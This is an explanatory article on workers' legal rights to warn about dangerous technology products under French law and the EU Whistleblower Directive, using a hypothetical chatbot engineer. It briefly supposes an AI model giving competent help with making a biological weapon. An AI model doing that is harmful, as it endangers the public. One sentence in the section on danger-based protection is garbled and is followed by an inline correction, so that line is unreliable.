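# Employees' rights to raise the alarm about public health risks from technology products

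## What is a right to raise the alarm about a dangerous product?

A right to raise the alarm about a dangerous product legally protects workers who warn that something their company makes or sells could seriously harm people. It usually allows them to disclose information that their employment contract would otherwise require them to keep confidential, and forbids their employer from punishing them for doing so. Some laws also require workers to give the warning. French lawyers call such a warning an *alerte*, and the English word "alert" can be used for any warning by a worker that a company's product or activity endangers people or breaks the law.

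Countries differ on who may raise the alarm, who may receive the report and how much evidence the worker needs. More fundamentally, some laws protect workers who report a serious danger even if it is lawful, while others protect only those who report a suspected breach of the law. This difference can matter a great deal for products as new as AI models, because legislators have written few rules about them and a serious danger may not breach any.

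### What employees know and what they risk

A manufacturer normally tests a product before selling it, so its staff see the failed tests, and later the complaint files, long before a regulator does. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum protection for people who report breaches of EU law. Its preamble states that people who work for an organisation are "often the first to know" about threats to the public interest that arise there, and that businesses in the manufacturing and distribution chain are the primary source of evidence about unsafe products.

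Tobacco is the standard example of what can happen when companies keep such knowledge to themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts how cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while from 1954 the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and the first compulsory warning on cigarette packs followed in 1966. The internal evidence came out only through litigation, which the companies settled in 1998. Outside researchers had published strong evidence of the link in the 1950s, so employees were not the only people who knew. But an employee could have added proof that the companies' public doubts contradicted their private findings.

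AI developers have a similar advantage over outsiders. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the companies that train the most capable models know the most about what those models can do and what risks they carry. Little of this information is public. They cite a 2024 index of 14 major developers, in which the average score for transparency about measures against risk was 31%. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from AIWI, an organisation that works on whistleblowing in the AI industry, argues that employees can detect risks significantly better than regulators because the technology develops rapidly and few outsiders understand it.

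The importance of employees' knowledge can be overstated. Bommasani and colleagues also observe that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harms from a technology, and that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of one this new. An employee's knowledge probably matters most before release, or when the evidence is in test results and internal messages that outsiders cannot see.

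Employees who raise the alarm can suffer retaliation and damage to their careers. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined 30 cases dating from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation at fault. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, most often harassment (27–37%) or unjust dismissal (20–30%), and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the person's career in 43–57% of cases and helped it in 17–30%. The lower figure in each range counts only confirmed cases, while the upper figure adds those where the information was unclear. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, most of them American, and all had succeeded in getting a warning across. The sample is therefore better evidence of the forms retaliation takes than of how likely it is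 for an ordinary employee who tells a manager about a faulty part.

An employee bound by a confidentiality agreement also risks a lawsuit as well as dismissal. In 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies complained in an open letter, Right to Warn, that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. The law singles workers out for protection because, according to the preamble to the Whistleblower Directive, they are economically vulnerable to the person they depend on for work. A customer who complains about the same product has no job to lose, and so doesn't need protection against retaliation.

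### Leaving dangerous work, warning about a product, blowing the whistle

Employees need different rights depending on what alarms them. Suppose a factory makes batteries that sometimes catch fire. A worker beside a smoking pallet may want to leave the building. A colleague in the test laboratory may realise that the same batteries will burn in customers' homes. Someone in the office may discover that the company forged the safety certificates.

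The worker beside the pallet needs a right to leave dangerous work. The ILO's *Occupational Safety and Health Convention* (1981), a treaty of the United Nations labour agency, protects workers who leave a work situation that they have good reason to think presents an imminent and serious danger to their own life or health. The European Union's *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989), the basic EU law on workplace safety, also protects workers who leave their workstation when facing "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger". In France, the employer cannot order such a worker back while the danger lasts, according to the safety site PréventionBTP.

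Workplace safety law also contains duties to speak. Under the 1989 directive, workers must immediately tell their employer about any work situation that they reasonably consider a serious and immediate danger. If they can't reach the responsible superior, workers must also be able to take steps themselves against a serious and imminent danger to others. But the law is about safety at work. A programmer whose software may injure strangers is not in danger at work, and leaving the office would not protect those strangers.

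The colleague in the test laboratory needs a right to warn about the product. The people in danger may never come near the workplace, and the warning is meant to get someone with power over the product to change it, recall it or hold it back. In France, employees must alert their employer immediately if they believe in good faith that the company's products or manufacturing processes pose a serious risk to public health or the environment, according to *Whistleblowers in company*, a page on Service-Public, the French government's information site.

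The forged certificates fall under general whistleblower laws. These laws cover many kinds of wrongdoing, from fraud and pollution to the misuse of personal data. They protect a worker who warns about a dangerous product only if the warning fits the legal definition of what people may report. The French general scheme, which Service-Public sets out alongside the rule on products, covers crimes, lesser offences and threats to the public interest. The Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of EU law in the fields it lists. The same warning can therefore fall under a general law, a product rule, both or neither.

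### Who receives the warning, and what counts as punishment

A worker makes an internal report by telling a manager or using a channel the company has designated for reports. An external report goes to a public authority competent to receive it, such as a product safety regulator. Public disclosure means making the information available to the public. The Whistleblower Directive uses the same three categories, and its preamble describes public disclosure fairly broadly, including posts on social media and information given to the press, elected officials, trade unions or campaign groups.

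The route matters because a law may protect a report to the employer but set extra conditions for protecting a conversation with a journalist. People often use more than one route. In the cases that Beri and Baker studied, half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it.

Retaliation is any detriment that someone imposes on a worker because of a report. The list in the Whistleblower Directive includes dismissal, withheld promotion, a poor performance review, a bad reference, the refusal of training, harm to the person's reputation on social media, blacklisting across an industry and referral to a psychiatrist. Threats and attempts also count, as do omissions such as letting a temporary contract lapse. The directive also requires penalties for people who bring vexatious legal proceedings against someone for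 reporting. The detriment must be linked to the report, so an employer may still close a department that it would have closed anyway. Disputes over retaliation often depend on whether the employer would have acted the same way without the report.

Employees who report a danger are usually protected even if they are wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds, meaning good reason, on what they knew at the time, to believe the report was true. Suppose a technician at a baby food company finds traces of a toxin in a batch and reports it, and a month later it turns out that a dirty instrument had contaminated the sample. The technician had reasonable grounds and keeps the protection, but would have none if they had invented the result. Under the Whistleblower Directive, reasonable suspicions are enough without positive proof, though unsubstantiated rumour is not. Motive is irrelevant too, so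 an employee with a grudge against the boss has the same protection as one who acts out of concern for customers.

### Danger-based and breach-based protection

Reasonable grounds to believe *what*, though? Here the laws divide.

Danger-based protection applies when a worker reports a serious danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Under the French rule on products, for example, an employee who believes in good faith that their company's new paint gives off vapours seriously harmful to children can raise the alert without naming a regulation that the paint violates.

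Breach-based protection applies only when a worker reports a suspected breach, either of any law or of one on a specified list. For example, Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers from retaliating against workers in the state who report violations of any law or regulation, whether inside the company or to the government. It does not protect a worker who discloses a serious risk to public safety that involves no violation. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, describes Section 1102.5 as the most important existing whistleblower law for employees of frontier AI companies.

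In long-regulated industries the two approaches will often give the same answer. A car maker that hides a brake defect endangers drivers and almost certainly breaks safety law, so the engineer who reports it can describe the problem either way. The approaches give different answers where a product is new or the rules are vague.

There are reasonable arguments for protecting only employees who report a breach of the law. The stated purpose of the Whistleblower Directive is to improve the enforcement of EU law, and on that view a report is useful because it tells an authority about something it has the power to stop. An authority may be unable to act on a lawful danger. A breach can also be checked against a legal text, whereas the seriousness of a danger is a matter of degree on which competent engineers can disagree. An employer may reasonably worry that staff who lost an argument about acceptable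 risk will disclose trade secrets outside the company and describe this as raising the alarm.

The argument against breach-based protection is that it works only where legislators have foreseen the danger. Right to Warn objected that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks it was concerned about were not yet regulated. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may clearly create a risk without violating any existing law. Breach-based protection also requires engineers to make legal judgments. They may know exactly what a test showed but have no idea whether a statute covers it. Beri and Baker expect this to be a particular problem in AI, where a developer may struggle to judge before release whether a system is high-risk. They propose an official body to advise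 people who are thinking of reporting.

The worry about vague dangers seems to me-free legal drafting to have a partial answer in the threshold.

[Correction: the sentence above is garbled and should read: "The worry about vague dangers has a partial answer in the threshold that a law sets."]

Danger-based laws protect only some warnings, and their wording varies considerably. *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, an essay on the labour law blog OnLabor, gives the hypothetical example of an employee who discloses that some AI models can induce emotional attachment in users and contribute to psychotic episodes. The essay argues that this would be a "substantial and specific danger" to public health but probably not a "catastrophic risk", two phrases from different American texts. A high enough threshold can therefore exclude a warning, just as a requirement to name a broken law can.

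### A hypothetical case: the chatbot engineer

A company with 300 staff develops a chatbot used by the public, including teenagers. One of its engineers sees internal test results showing that, in long conversations, a new version reinforces suicidal thoughts in some teenage users. Managers decide to release the new version.

The engineer is an employee who learned of the results through work. The danger is to users, not to the engineer's own health or safety. The company has not clearly broken any law.

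## How does the French right of alert on public health work?

Two French laws can protect employees who raise the alarm about a danger, even if no law has been broken. Articles L4133-1 to L4133-4 of the Labour Code give workers a right of alert for dangers to public health and the environment, which they exercise by warning their employer. The general whistleblower law of 2016, known as Sapin II, covers any threat to the general interest and also protects reports to public authorities. The Labour Code articles were written with asbestos and solvents in mind, so their wording may not cover a chatbot.

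### Origins in asbestos and solvents

The Labour Code articles come from a law of 16 April 2013, often called the loi Blandin after Senator Marie-Christine Blandin, who proposed it. Before then, the rights of alert inside companies mostly concerned dangers to staff. Blin-Franchomme and Desbarats's *Regards sur l'alerte écologique* explains that a company's health and safety committee could in principle raise an alert only when employees' lives or health were in serious and imminent danger. A 2009 environmental law had asked unions and employers to discuss extending internal alerts to public health. *Regards sur l'alerte écologique* also describes the case of André Cicolella, a researcher at the workplace safety institute INRS, who lost his job in 1994 after warning about glycol ethers, a family of solvents.

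The history of asbestos was the most striking argument for a new law. The National Assembly's committee report on the bill, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires sociales* (Roumegas, 2013), traced the warnings back to 1906, when a labour inspector in Caen published a note on conditions in asbestos mills. A century later, a Senate report estimated that compensating the victims would cost €26 billion to €37 billion over twenty years. Roumegas argued that France could have avoided many such tragedies if people had listened to the early warnings.

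### From the worker's belief to the employer's answer

Article L4133-1 covers serious risks to public health or the environment from products or manufacturing processes "used or implemented by the establishment", as translated in French Business Law's *Article L4133-1 of the French Labour Code*. The worker must believe in good faith that such a risk exists, but doesn't have to prove it. The risk doesn't have to be imminent, unlike the danger that entitles someone to leave their workstation, so a solvent that may cause cancer in twenty years would qualify.

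The article gives workers a duty as well as a right. In the French text, the worker *alerte immédiatement l'employeur* ("immediately alerts the employer"), and French statutes commonly use the present tense for obligations. OPPBTP's *Article L4133-1 du Code du travail*, a commentary by the construction industry's safety body, uses the word *doit* ("must"). Articles L4133-1 to L4133-4 set no penalty for a worker who stays silent, so the duty is probably most useful as a defence against accusations of disloyalty, because the worker can show that the Labour Code required the alert.

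The alert then has to go into writing. Ministère du Travail's *Décret no 2014-324 du 11 mars 2014* (2014) added Articles D4133-1 to D4133-3 to the code, which require a special register with numbered pages. The worker dates and signs an entry that identifies:

- the product or process that the worker believes to be dangerous;
- where applicable, the potential consequences for public health or the environment;
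- any other information that would help someone assess the alert.

The employer is responsible for the register and must let staff representatives consult it, so the worker cannot stay anonymous to management or the representatives. But the worker gains dated proof of what the company knew, which could matter a great deal if the employer later claims that nobody raised the problem. The current articles do not expressly make the register entry a condition of protection, so someone who warned the employer only by email would have an argument for protection, though with weaker evidence.

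Finally, the employer must tell the worker what it intends to do about the alert. Article L4133-1 sets no deadline for this answer and does not require the employer to change, recall or delay the product. An employer who replies that it has considered the alert and will keep selling the product appears to have complied.

### When a staff representative raises the alert

A worker can also take the problem to a member of the *comité social et économique* (CSE), the elected staff committee in French companies. Under Article L4133-2 of the French Labour Code, a committee representative who finds, directly or through an employee, that a product or process poses a serious risk must immediately alert the employer. The employer must then examine the situation with the representative and say what it will do.

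This has two advantages for the worker. Management has to discuss the danger with the representative, which Article L4133-1 alone does not require. The representative also signs the register entry, and the rules on its contents do not require it to name the employee who supplied the information.

The standard may be slightly stricter for representatives, however. A worker need only believe (*estime*) in good faith that there is a serious risk, whereas a representative has to find (*constate*) one. A cautious representative may therefore want to see the test results before signing.

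Article L4133-4 requires the employer to inform the CSE of every alert, whoever raised it. The older text in OPPBTP's *Article L4133-4 du Code du travail* also required the employer to tell the CSE about the follow-up. A 2022 reform removed that requirement, so the CSE now has to ask what happened after an alert.

### What the 2022 reform took away and added

Older guides to this right describe a further step that no longer exists. If the worker and employer disagreed about whether an alert was justified, or the employer took no action within a month, the worker or CSE member could refer the matter to the prefect, the state's representative in the *département*. OPPBTP's *Article L4133-3 du Code du travail*, dated June 2022, describes this step. The reform, Journal officiel's *LOI n° 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022* (2022), replaced the whole article.

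The loss may be smaller than it looks, because the old article gave the prefect no power to order anything and no deadline for replying. Prefects have powers under other laws, over polluting factories for example, but it is hard to see which of them would have helped with dangerous software. Writing to the prefect today could even be a mistake. Prefects are not on the government's list of authorities that receive whistleblowers' reports, so the letter may not count as a protected external report.

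Article L4133-3, which used to provide for the referral, now forbids employers to dismiss, punish or discriminate against a worker for raising an alert under Article L4133-1. The ban extends to pay, training, promotion and performance reviews. The worker also receives most of the protection that Sapin II gives to other whistleblowers, including its rules on proof and on liability for damage.

The new article protects "the persons mentioned in Article L. 4133-1", meaning workers, but does not mention CSE members who act under Article L. 4133-2. This may not matter much in practice, since a CSE member is also a worker and could rely on Article L. 4133-1 as one. Service-Public treats both groups as specifically protected.

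### The second route: Sapin II

Sapin II protects people who report certain kinds of information in good faith and without direct financial reward. The information can concern a crime, a lesser offence, a violation of French, EU or certain international rules, or an attempt to conceal such a violation. It can also concern "a threat or harm to the general interest", even if no one has broken a law.

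The 2016 definition, which the Assemblée nationale quotes in its account of the law, covered only serious threats or harm to the general interest and required the whistleblower to be disinterested. Ucanss, the employers' federation of the French social security bodies, notes that the 2022 reform removed the condition of seriousness and replaced the requirement of disinterest with the rule on financial reward. As a result, an employee who warns about a moderate danger to public health may now qualify under the general law but fail the "serious risk" test in the Labour Code article written for health.

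A victim who acts only on their own behalf is not a whistleblower, according to *La protection des lanceurs d'alerte en France* (2026), a report by the Défenseur des droits, the independent authority that defends rights and freedoms in France. The law also excludes information covered by defence secrecy, medical secrecy, lawyers' professional secrecy and the secrecy of judicial deliberations and investigations, but it does not exclude trade secrets. A confidentiality agreement cannot remove the protection, because the law makes any waiver of whistleblowers' rights void.

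A worker can use both the special right to raise health alerts and the general right under Sapin II, if Sapin II's conditions are met. Sapin II normally gives way where another law provides its own scheme for reporting violations and protecting the people who report them. However, the 2022 reform added an opening phrase to Articles L4133-1 and L4133-2 that preserves the right to use Sapin II.

#### How the two routes compare

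Sapin II covers more people: current and former employees, job applicants, shareholders, directors, and contractors and their staff. It also protects people and non-profit organisations that help a whistleblower make a report, whereas Article L4133-3 does not mention a colleague who helps draft the entry in the health register.

The general law also sets firmer rules for the employer's response. Companies with at least 50 employees must have an internal procedure for reports. Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2022-1284 du 3 octobre 2022* (2022) sets the terms. The company has seven working days to acknowledge a report in writing, then three months to explain what it has done or plans to do to check the allegations and, where appropriate, correct the problem. If the allegations appear to be true, the company must use the means at its disposal to remedy the problem. The Labour Code sets no such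 obligation for health alerts.

Confidentiality is another difference. The company must keep a Sapin II whistleblower's identity confidential and let only designated staff see the report. People may also report anonymously, and they have the same protection as other whistleblowers if their identity later becomes known. An employee who fears colleagues' reactions may reasonably prefer this to signing a register.

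The most important difference, though, is that a Sapin II whistleblower can go straight to a designated authority, the courts, the Defender of Rights or a competent EU body, while an alert under Article L4133-1 goes only to the employer. Sapin II also protects public disclosure in certain cases, such as serious and imminent danger.

After retaliation, workers get much the same help under either route. In a lawsuit, the worker must present facts that suggest a protected report, and the employer must then prove that its decision was duly justified. The judge can order the employer to advance the worker's legal costs, and living expenses if the worker's finances have seriously deteriorated because of the report. A company that brings an abusive lawsuit against a whistleblower risks a civil fine of up to €60,000.

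Whistleblowers are also exempt from liability for damage that their report causes, but only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that reporting *all* of the information was necessary to protect the interests at stake. An engineer who sends an authority the relevant safety tests is in a much better position than one who sends the company's entire code base. The law also exempts whistleblowers from criminal liability for taking documents, such as copies of the tests, that contain information they learned lawfully, but not for breaking into a colleague's account to find out what the tests showed.

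### Is a trained model a "product or manufacturing process"?

Unlike Sapin II, the Labour Code requires the danger to come from a product. French courts do not appear to have ruled on whether the Code's wording covers software or a trained AI model.

The case for a narrow reading starts with the wording, since "manufacturing processes" suggests a factory, and "products" beside it suggests the things a factory handles or makes. The articles also sit in the part of the Labour Code on health and safety at work. The dangers Roumegas discussed were mostly physical substances, such as asbestos, glycol ethers, pesticides, nanoparticles and the drug Mediator. On this view, the legislators wanted alerts about toxic materials to cover dangers to neighbours and customers as well as workers, and never considered chatbots.

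But the text does not limit products to physical objects, and the risks discussed in 2013 were not all chemical. Roumegas also mentioned public concern about electromagnetic waves. He wanted institutions to take more notice of early warnings about dangers that experts had not yet recognised, and a rule with that purpose would be of little use if it covered only the technologies that existed when it was written. In ordinary language a chatbot is a product, and one could describe training as the process of manufacturing a model. A broad reading also places little burden on the employer, because the alert stays inside the company.

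It is also unclear which products count as "used or implemented by the establishment". The phrase fits a solvent on a production line better than a tin of paint that has left the factory. It may fit a chatbot fairly well, because a company that runs the model on its own servers uses it every time a customer types a message. The argument is weaker for a model that the company has released for anyone to download and run. It is also weaker for staff in a French sales office whose parent company trains and operates the model abroad, because the employer could say that the French establishment does neither.

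The broad reading seems better for a chatbot that a French company builds and operates itself, but an employee can't be sure that a court would agree. This doubt affects the procedure more than the employee's protection. If the narrow reading is right, the employee has no specific duty to raise the alert, and the rules on the register and the CSE don't apply. Sapin II can still protect the employee if the report meets the law's conditions.

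### Which authority would take an alert about AI?

The 2022 decree lists, by field, the authorities designated to receive external reports. Artificial intelligence is not one of the fields, and the list leaves out Arcom, the regulator of broadcasting and online platforms. It also leaves out the national commission on health and environmental alerts that the 2013 law created. The regulatory framework had not changed by May 2026, according to the Défenseur des droits.

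An employee therefore has to choose an authority based on the kind of harm. The fields below come from the decree in the Journal officiel, but the examples are only suggestions of what might fit.

| Authority | Field in the decree | An AI alert that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| DGCCRF, the consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate | Product safety and conformity; consumer protection | A chatbot sold to the public that harms its users |
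| Santé publique France, the national public health agency | Public health | Evidence that a widely used AI companion worsens depression |
| Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), which evaluates health care | Public health | A diagnostic tool that misses a dangerous condition |
| CNIL, the data protection authority | Privacy and personal data; security of information systems | A model that reveals patients' records |
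| ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency | Privacy and personal data; security of information systems | A coding agent that opens hospital networks to attack |
| Defender of Rights | Children's rights; discrimination | A product that endangers minors |

For most consumer AI products, the DGCCRF seems the natural choice because it is listed under both product safety and consumer protection. Choosing the wrong authority should delay the report but not remove the employee's protection. An authority that considers a report outside its remit must forward it without delay to the competent authority or the Defender of Rights, and tell the whistleblower. People can also ask the Defender where to report before they contact anyone else. According to Service-Public, the Defender can also give an opinion on whether someone qualifies as a whistleblower.

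An authority that receives a report must acknowledge it within seven working days and explain its response within three months, or six in complex cases. If the allegations appear to be true, it must use the means at its disposal to remedy the problem. But Sapin II gives it no new powers over products, so it has to rely on consumer law, data protection law or whatever other legislation it enforces. French law can therefore protect an employee for reporting a lawful danger that the authority has no power to stop.

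None of the designated authorities specialises in the safety of AI models, so some AI risks do not fit the list. For example, an employee might discover that a model gives competent help with making a biological weapon. This is plainly a threat to the general interest, and the public health agencies would have reason to care. But the Defender of Rights would probably be the safest first recipient, because its role includes directing reports to whoever is best placed to handle them.

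### The chatbot engineer in France

Suppose the hypothetical chatbot company is French. With 300 staff, it must have an internal reporting procedure and should also have a CSE.

Under the Labour Code, the engineer should alert the employer immediately. The entry in the register would identify the new version, describe the test results on suicidal thoughts and explain that some teenagers could harm themselves. The company would have to inform the CSE of the alert and tell the engineer what it intended to do. If the engineer also persuaded a CSE member to raise an alert, management would have to examine the results with that member. Neither the alerts nor the joint examination would suspend the release.

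Sending the same warning through the company's Sapin II channel would be sensible, because if a court later decided that a chatbot was not a "product", the engineer could still point to an internal report under the general law. Sapin II requires an internal report to concern facts that have happened or are very likely to happen in the company. The engineer's report should meet this requirement, since the tests exist and the managers have already made their decision.

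The managers might reply, perhaps correctly, that every chatbot carries some risk and that the new version is safer than the old one in other respects. To be protected, the engineer must have acted in good faith but does not have to prove the managers wrong. Good faith would be much harder to defend if the engineer knew the test was faulty, or that a repeat had found no problem, and left this out of the alert.

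Timing is a bigger worry, because giving the company three months to respond is of little use if the release is a week away. The engineer can instead report directly to the DGCCRF, or to the Defender of Rights because the users at risk include children. But both also have up to three months to respond, and neither has to halt the release in the meantime.

Six months later, the engineer receives a poor performance review and loses a bonus. The register entry and the acknowledgement from the Sapin II channel would help show that the engineer had made a protected alert, and the company would then have to justify its decision. It might well succeed if it could produce complaints about missed deadlines from before the alert, but it would find that much harder if the engineer's reviews had been excellent until the week of the alert.

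## When does EU law protect a warning about a product?

The Whistleblower Directive, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2019, protects workers who warn about a product if they reasonably believe that the problem involves a breach of certain EU laws. A serious danger is not enough on its own. To qualify, a worker must:

1. have learned of the problem through work;
2. report a matter that falls within the directive's list of fields and laws;
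3. report a breach, which includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules;
4. have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the directive covers it;
5. use one of the reporting routes that the directive recognises.

An EU directive requires member states to pass national laws to carry it out. In a dispute with an employer, a worker will normally rely on the national law, which must provide at least the protection that the directive requires.

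### Who can qualify

The directive can protect employees, freelancers, shareholders, directors, volunteers and trainees, as well as people who work for a contractor or supplier. It can also protect former workers who report what they learned in their old job, and applicants who report what they learned during recruitment.

Suppliers matter particularly for product safety. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that suppliers are much closer to information about how a company makes or imports unsafe goods. For example, staff at an airbag factory may discover a fault before the car maker does.

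The ban on retaliation also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report, and anyone who helps the worker in confidence. If an engineer reports a danger, the company may not respond by dismissing the engineer's husband from its accounts department.

### What "product safety" and "public health" contain

The directive lists ten fields, and its Annex names the EU laws that belong to each. These are the fields most likely to matter for a dangerous product:

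| Field | Main laws in the Annex | A warning that would probably fit |
|---|---|---|
| Product safety | General product safety; rules for specific manufactured goods; approval of vehicles; weapons and explosives | A toy with parts that choke small children |
| Public health | Blood, tissues and organs; medicines; patients' rights in other member states; tobacco | A drug maker that hides side effects found in a trial |
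| Consumer protection | Prices; sales contracts; digital content and services; unfair commercial practices; credit | Advertising that conceals a known defect |
| Food safety | General food law; official controls | Contaminated baby food |
| Environment | Chemicals; waste; air and water pollution | A banned chemical in a cleaning spray |
| Privacy and network security | Data protection; electronic communications; security of information systems | An app that exposes patients' records |

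Product safety is the most useful of these fields because EU general product safety law requires businesses to sell only safe consumer products. A bookcase that topples onto children may therefore breach EU law even if no regulation mentions bookcases. Because a serious danger in an ordinary consumer product will often be a breach, the directive can come fairly close to protecting warnings about danger itself.

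The Annex still cites the 2001 directive on general product safety, which a 2023 regulation has replaced. This shouldn't matter, because under the preamble a reference to a replaced law becomes a reference to the new one.

"Public health" has a much narrower meaning in the directive than in ordinary use. The Annex includes nothing on mental health, addiction or the health effects of consumer technology. One of its headings mentions "devices of medical use", but all the laws under that heading concern medicines. Medical devices are covered under product safety instead. A video game that causes severe sleep loss in children would therefore fall outside the directive's meaning of public health, even though an employee who discovered the problem could reasonably describe it that way.

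According to the preamble, legislators chose the listed fields because enforcement needed strengthening there, too few whistleblowers came forward and breaches could cause serious harm. But the list can seem arbitrary to a worker. A laboratory technician can report under the directive that batteries catch fire in customers' homes, while a colleague who reports that the factory breaks the rules on protecting its own staff from the same fires must rely on other laws for protection. NEIWA (2026), the network of Europe's whistleblowing authorities, gives workers' health and safety as an example of what the directive leaves out.

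Two broad categories do not depend on the Annex in the same way. The first, the EU's financial interests, will rarely matter for dangerous products. The second is the internal market, in which goods and services move freely between member states. A lawyer could argue that this category covers breaches of any EU rule on the sale of goods or services, even one missing from the Annex. But the directive's examples concern competition, state aid and corporate tax, so a worker would be unwise to rely on this argument alone.

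### What counts as a breach

A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful or defeats the object or purpose of the rules. Suppose a company sells small magnetic animals in cartoon packaging but labels them as desk ornaments for adults to avoid the safety tests for toys. Even if the label were lawful, an employee could argue that it defeated the purpose of the toy safety rules.

The scope of this argument is unclear. The preamble links it to the EU Court of Justice's case law on abusive practices, and its most obvious use is in corporate tax. It also applies only when a company is defeating the purpose of a rule, so it does not make every dangerous business decision a breach.

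Under the directive, workers can report a breach that has not yet happened but is very likely to, as well as an attempt to conceal a breach. Being able to report early is essential for warnings about products that are not yet on sale.

Some national laws are narrower than the directive. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024), a report on how member states carried out the directive, several had left out conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. Several had also omitted important parts of the definition of reportable information, such as reasonable suspicions or breaches that are very likely to occur.

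### Being wrong about the law

Workers who make an honest mistake about the facts can keep their protection, as in the example of the contaminated baby food sample. They can also keep it if they wrongly believe that the directive covers their information, but they need reasonable grounds for that belief.

An employee who reports a breach can still qualify for protection after a reasonable mistake about whether a rule applies. For example, a technician might report a talking doll for breaking the toy safety rules, and a court might later decide that the doll is a collector's item, which those rules do not cover. Allowing for such mistakes partly answers the objection that protecting only reports of legal breaches forces engineers to make legal judgments. It could be particularly important for new technologies, where even lawyers disagree about which rules apply.

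It does not help a worker who knows that no listed law covers the danger. It may also do little to reassure someone who must decide whether to speak before any court has considered the question. NEIWA reports that people often cannot tell whether their concern is within the directive's scope, which can delay or deter a report. The EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and civil society groups, raises the same concern about limiting protection to specific areas of EU law in its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*.

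Workers have little case law to guide them. According to a handbook from the European Whistleblowing Institute, the EU court's preliminary rulings have only begun to clarify the directive's provisions. Member states must provide free, independent advice, which the preamble suggests should include whether the rules cover a person's information. However, the European Commission found that some national laws require only that information be published on a website.

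Some of NEIWA's members propose a stricter test that would remove protection from unsubstantiated reports, even where the worker believed the information was true and within the directive's scope. This would spare authorities some poor reports but make speaking up riskier for a worker who has seen one alarming test result and has no access to the other results.

### Internal channels, deadlines and confidentiality

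As in France, employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel for reports. Some smaller businesses, mainly in finance and transport, need one too. Member states may extend the duty to other small employers after assessing the risks of their activities, particularly to the environment and public health. An AI start-up with 20 staff could therefore build a widely used product without having to set up a channel, though its workers could still report to an authority.

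Companies with 50 to 249 workers may share resources for receiving and investigating reports. Larger companies must have their own channel, even if they belong to a group. The Commission criticised member states that let corporate groups use a single channel for all their companies, because the directive is meant to keep channels close to workers and accessible. A large European subsidiary of an American technology company should not rely only on a hotline at headquarters.

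The deadlines are almost the same as under Sapin II. The employer must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback, with reasons, within another three months. An authority can take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases.

An impartial person or department must follow up the report diligently, but the feedback the worker receives may not include a solution. According to the preamble, a company may still be deciding what to do after three months, in which case it should tell the worker so and explain what further feedback to expect.

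Only authorised staff may know who made the report, or see details that could identify the worker indirectly, unless the worker explicitly agrees otherwise. An investigation or court case may require the worker's identity to be disclosed, but the worker should normally receive a written explanation first. The worker's identity will be hard to keep confidential if only three people ran the test that the report describes. Member states can choose whether employers must accept anonymous reports.

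#### Is telling a manager enough?

Many workers will first mention a danger to their manager. The directive defines internal reporting broadly, as communicating information within an organisation, but it protects people who report "in accordance with" its rules on internal channels, so it is unclear whether telling a manager counts.

In one Danish case, a municipal employee complained directly to management and the chief legal officer without using the whistleblower scheme. The Eastern High Court decided that the Danish whistleblower law did not protect the employee, according to the law firm Littler.

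This seems harsh on someone who did what most employers would want. NEIWA notes that many people go to their manager before they use the official channel, and risk retaliation without protection in the meantime. Its members have asked for the directive to be clarified. Until it is, a worker who tells a manager about a danger would be wise to send the same warning through the official channel on the same day.

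### Retaliation and the burden of proof

The directive's ban on retaliation covers pay cuts, unwanted transfers and changes to working hours. It also applies to harm to people who are not employees, such as the cancellation of a freelancer's contract.

Workers must have access to full compensation for any damage and to interim relief, such as a court order that suspends a dismissal until the case ends. Member states must punish both those who retaliate and workers who knowingly report false information.

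The hardest part of a retaliation case is usually proving why the employer acted, because the employer controls most of the evidence. The directive therefore reverses the burden of proof. Suppose a chemist at a toy company reports through the internal channel in March that a paint contains more lead than the law allows. In May the company dismisses the chemist, saying it needs to cut laboratory jobs. The company would then have to prove that this was the reason for the dismissal.

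1. The chemist must show that they made a report and suffered harm. The acknowledgement of the report and the dismissal letter should be enough, if the report qualifies for protection.
2. The court then presumes that the dismissal was retaliation. The chemist does not need to find an email in which a manager admits it.
3. The company must prove that it had duly justified grounds for the dismissal. A plan from January that selected the chemist's job for closure would be strong evidence. If the company wrote the plan in April and kept two less experienced chemists, it would probably lose.

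The case is harder if the company really did need to cut a job but chose the chemist partly because of the report. The directive's article on the burden of proof requires "duly justified grounds", which the company might say it had. The preamble is stricter and requires the employer to show that its action was "not linked in any way" to the report. The Commission describes the rule just as strictly. On that reading, the need to cut a job would not excuse the company if the report influenced its choice.

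The reversed burden of proof can decide a case. A Czech court relied on it when it ruled for the former head of an independent railway authority, whose office the government had abolished, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Landmark Whistleblower Case Shows the Unfolding Potential of EU Whistleblowing Directive*.

To benefit from whistleblower protection, an employee must first establish that they made a lawful report and then that they suffered a disadvantage, according to Heuking's *Invalidity of a termination due to violation of the Whistleblower Protection Act?*, a law firm's account of a German dismissal case. Vague remarks and ordinary disagreements at work do not count as a report.

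Employers worry that any unwelcome decision after a report will look like retaliation. Heuking (2026) notes that German employers are regularly advised to document their reasons for such decisions with particular care. These records protect honest employers, but they can also help a dishonest one disguise retaliation.

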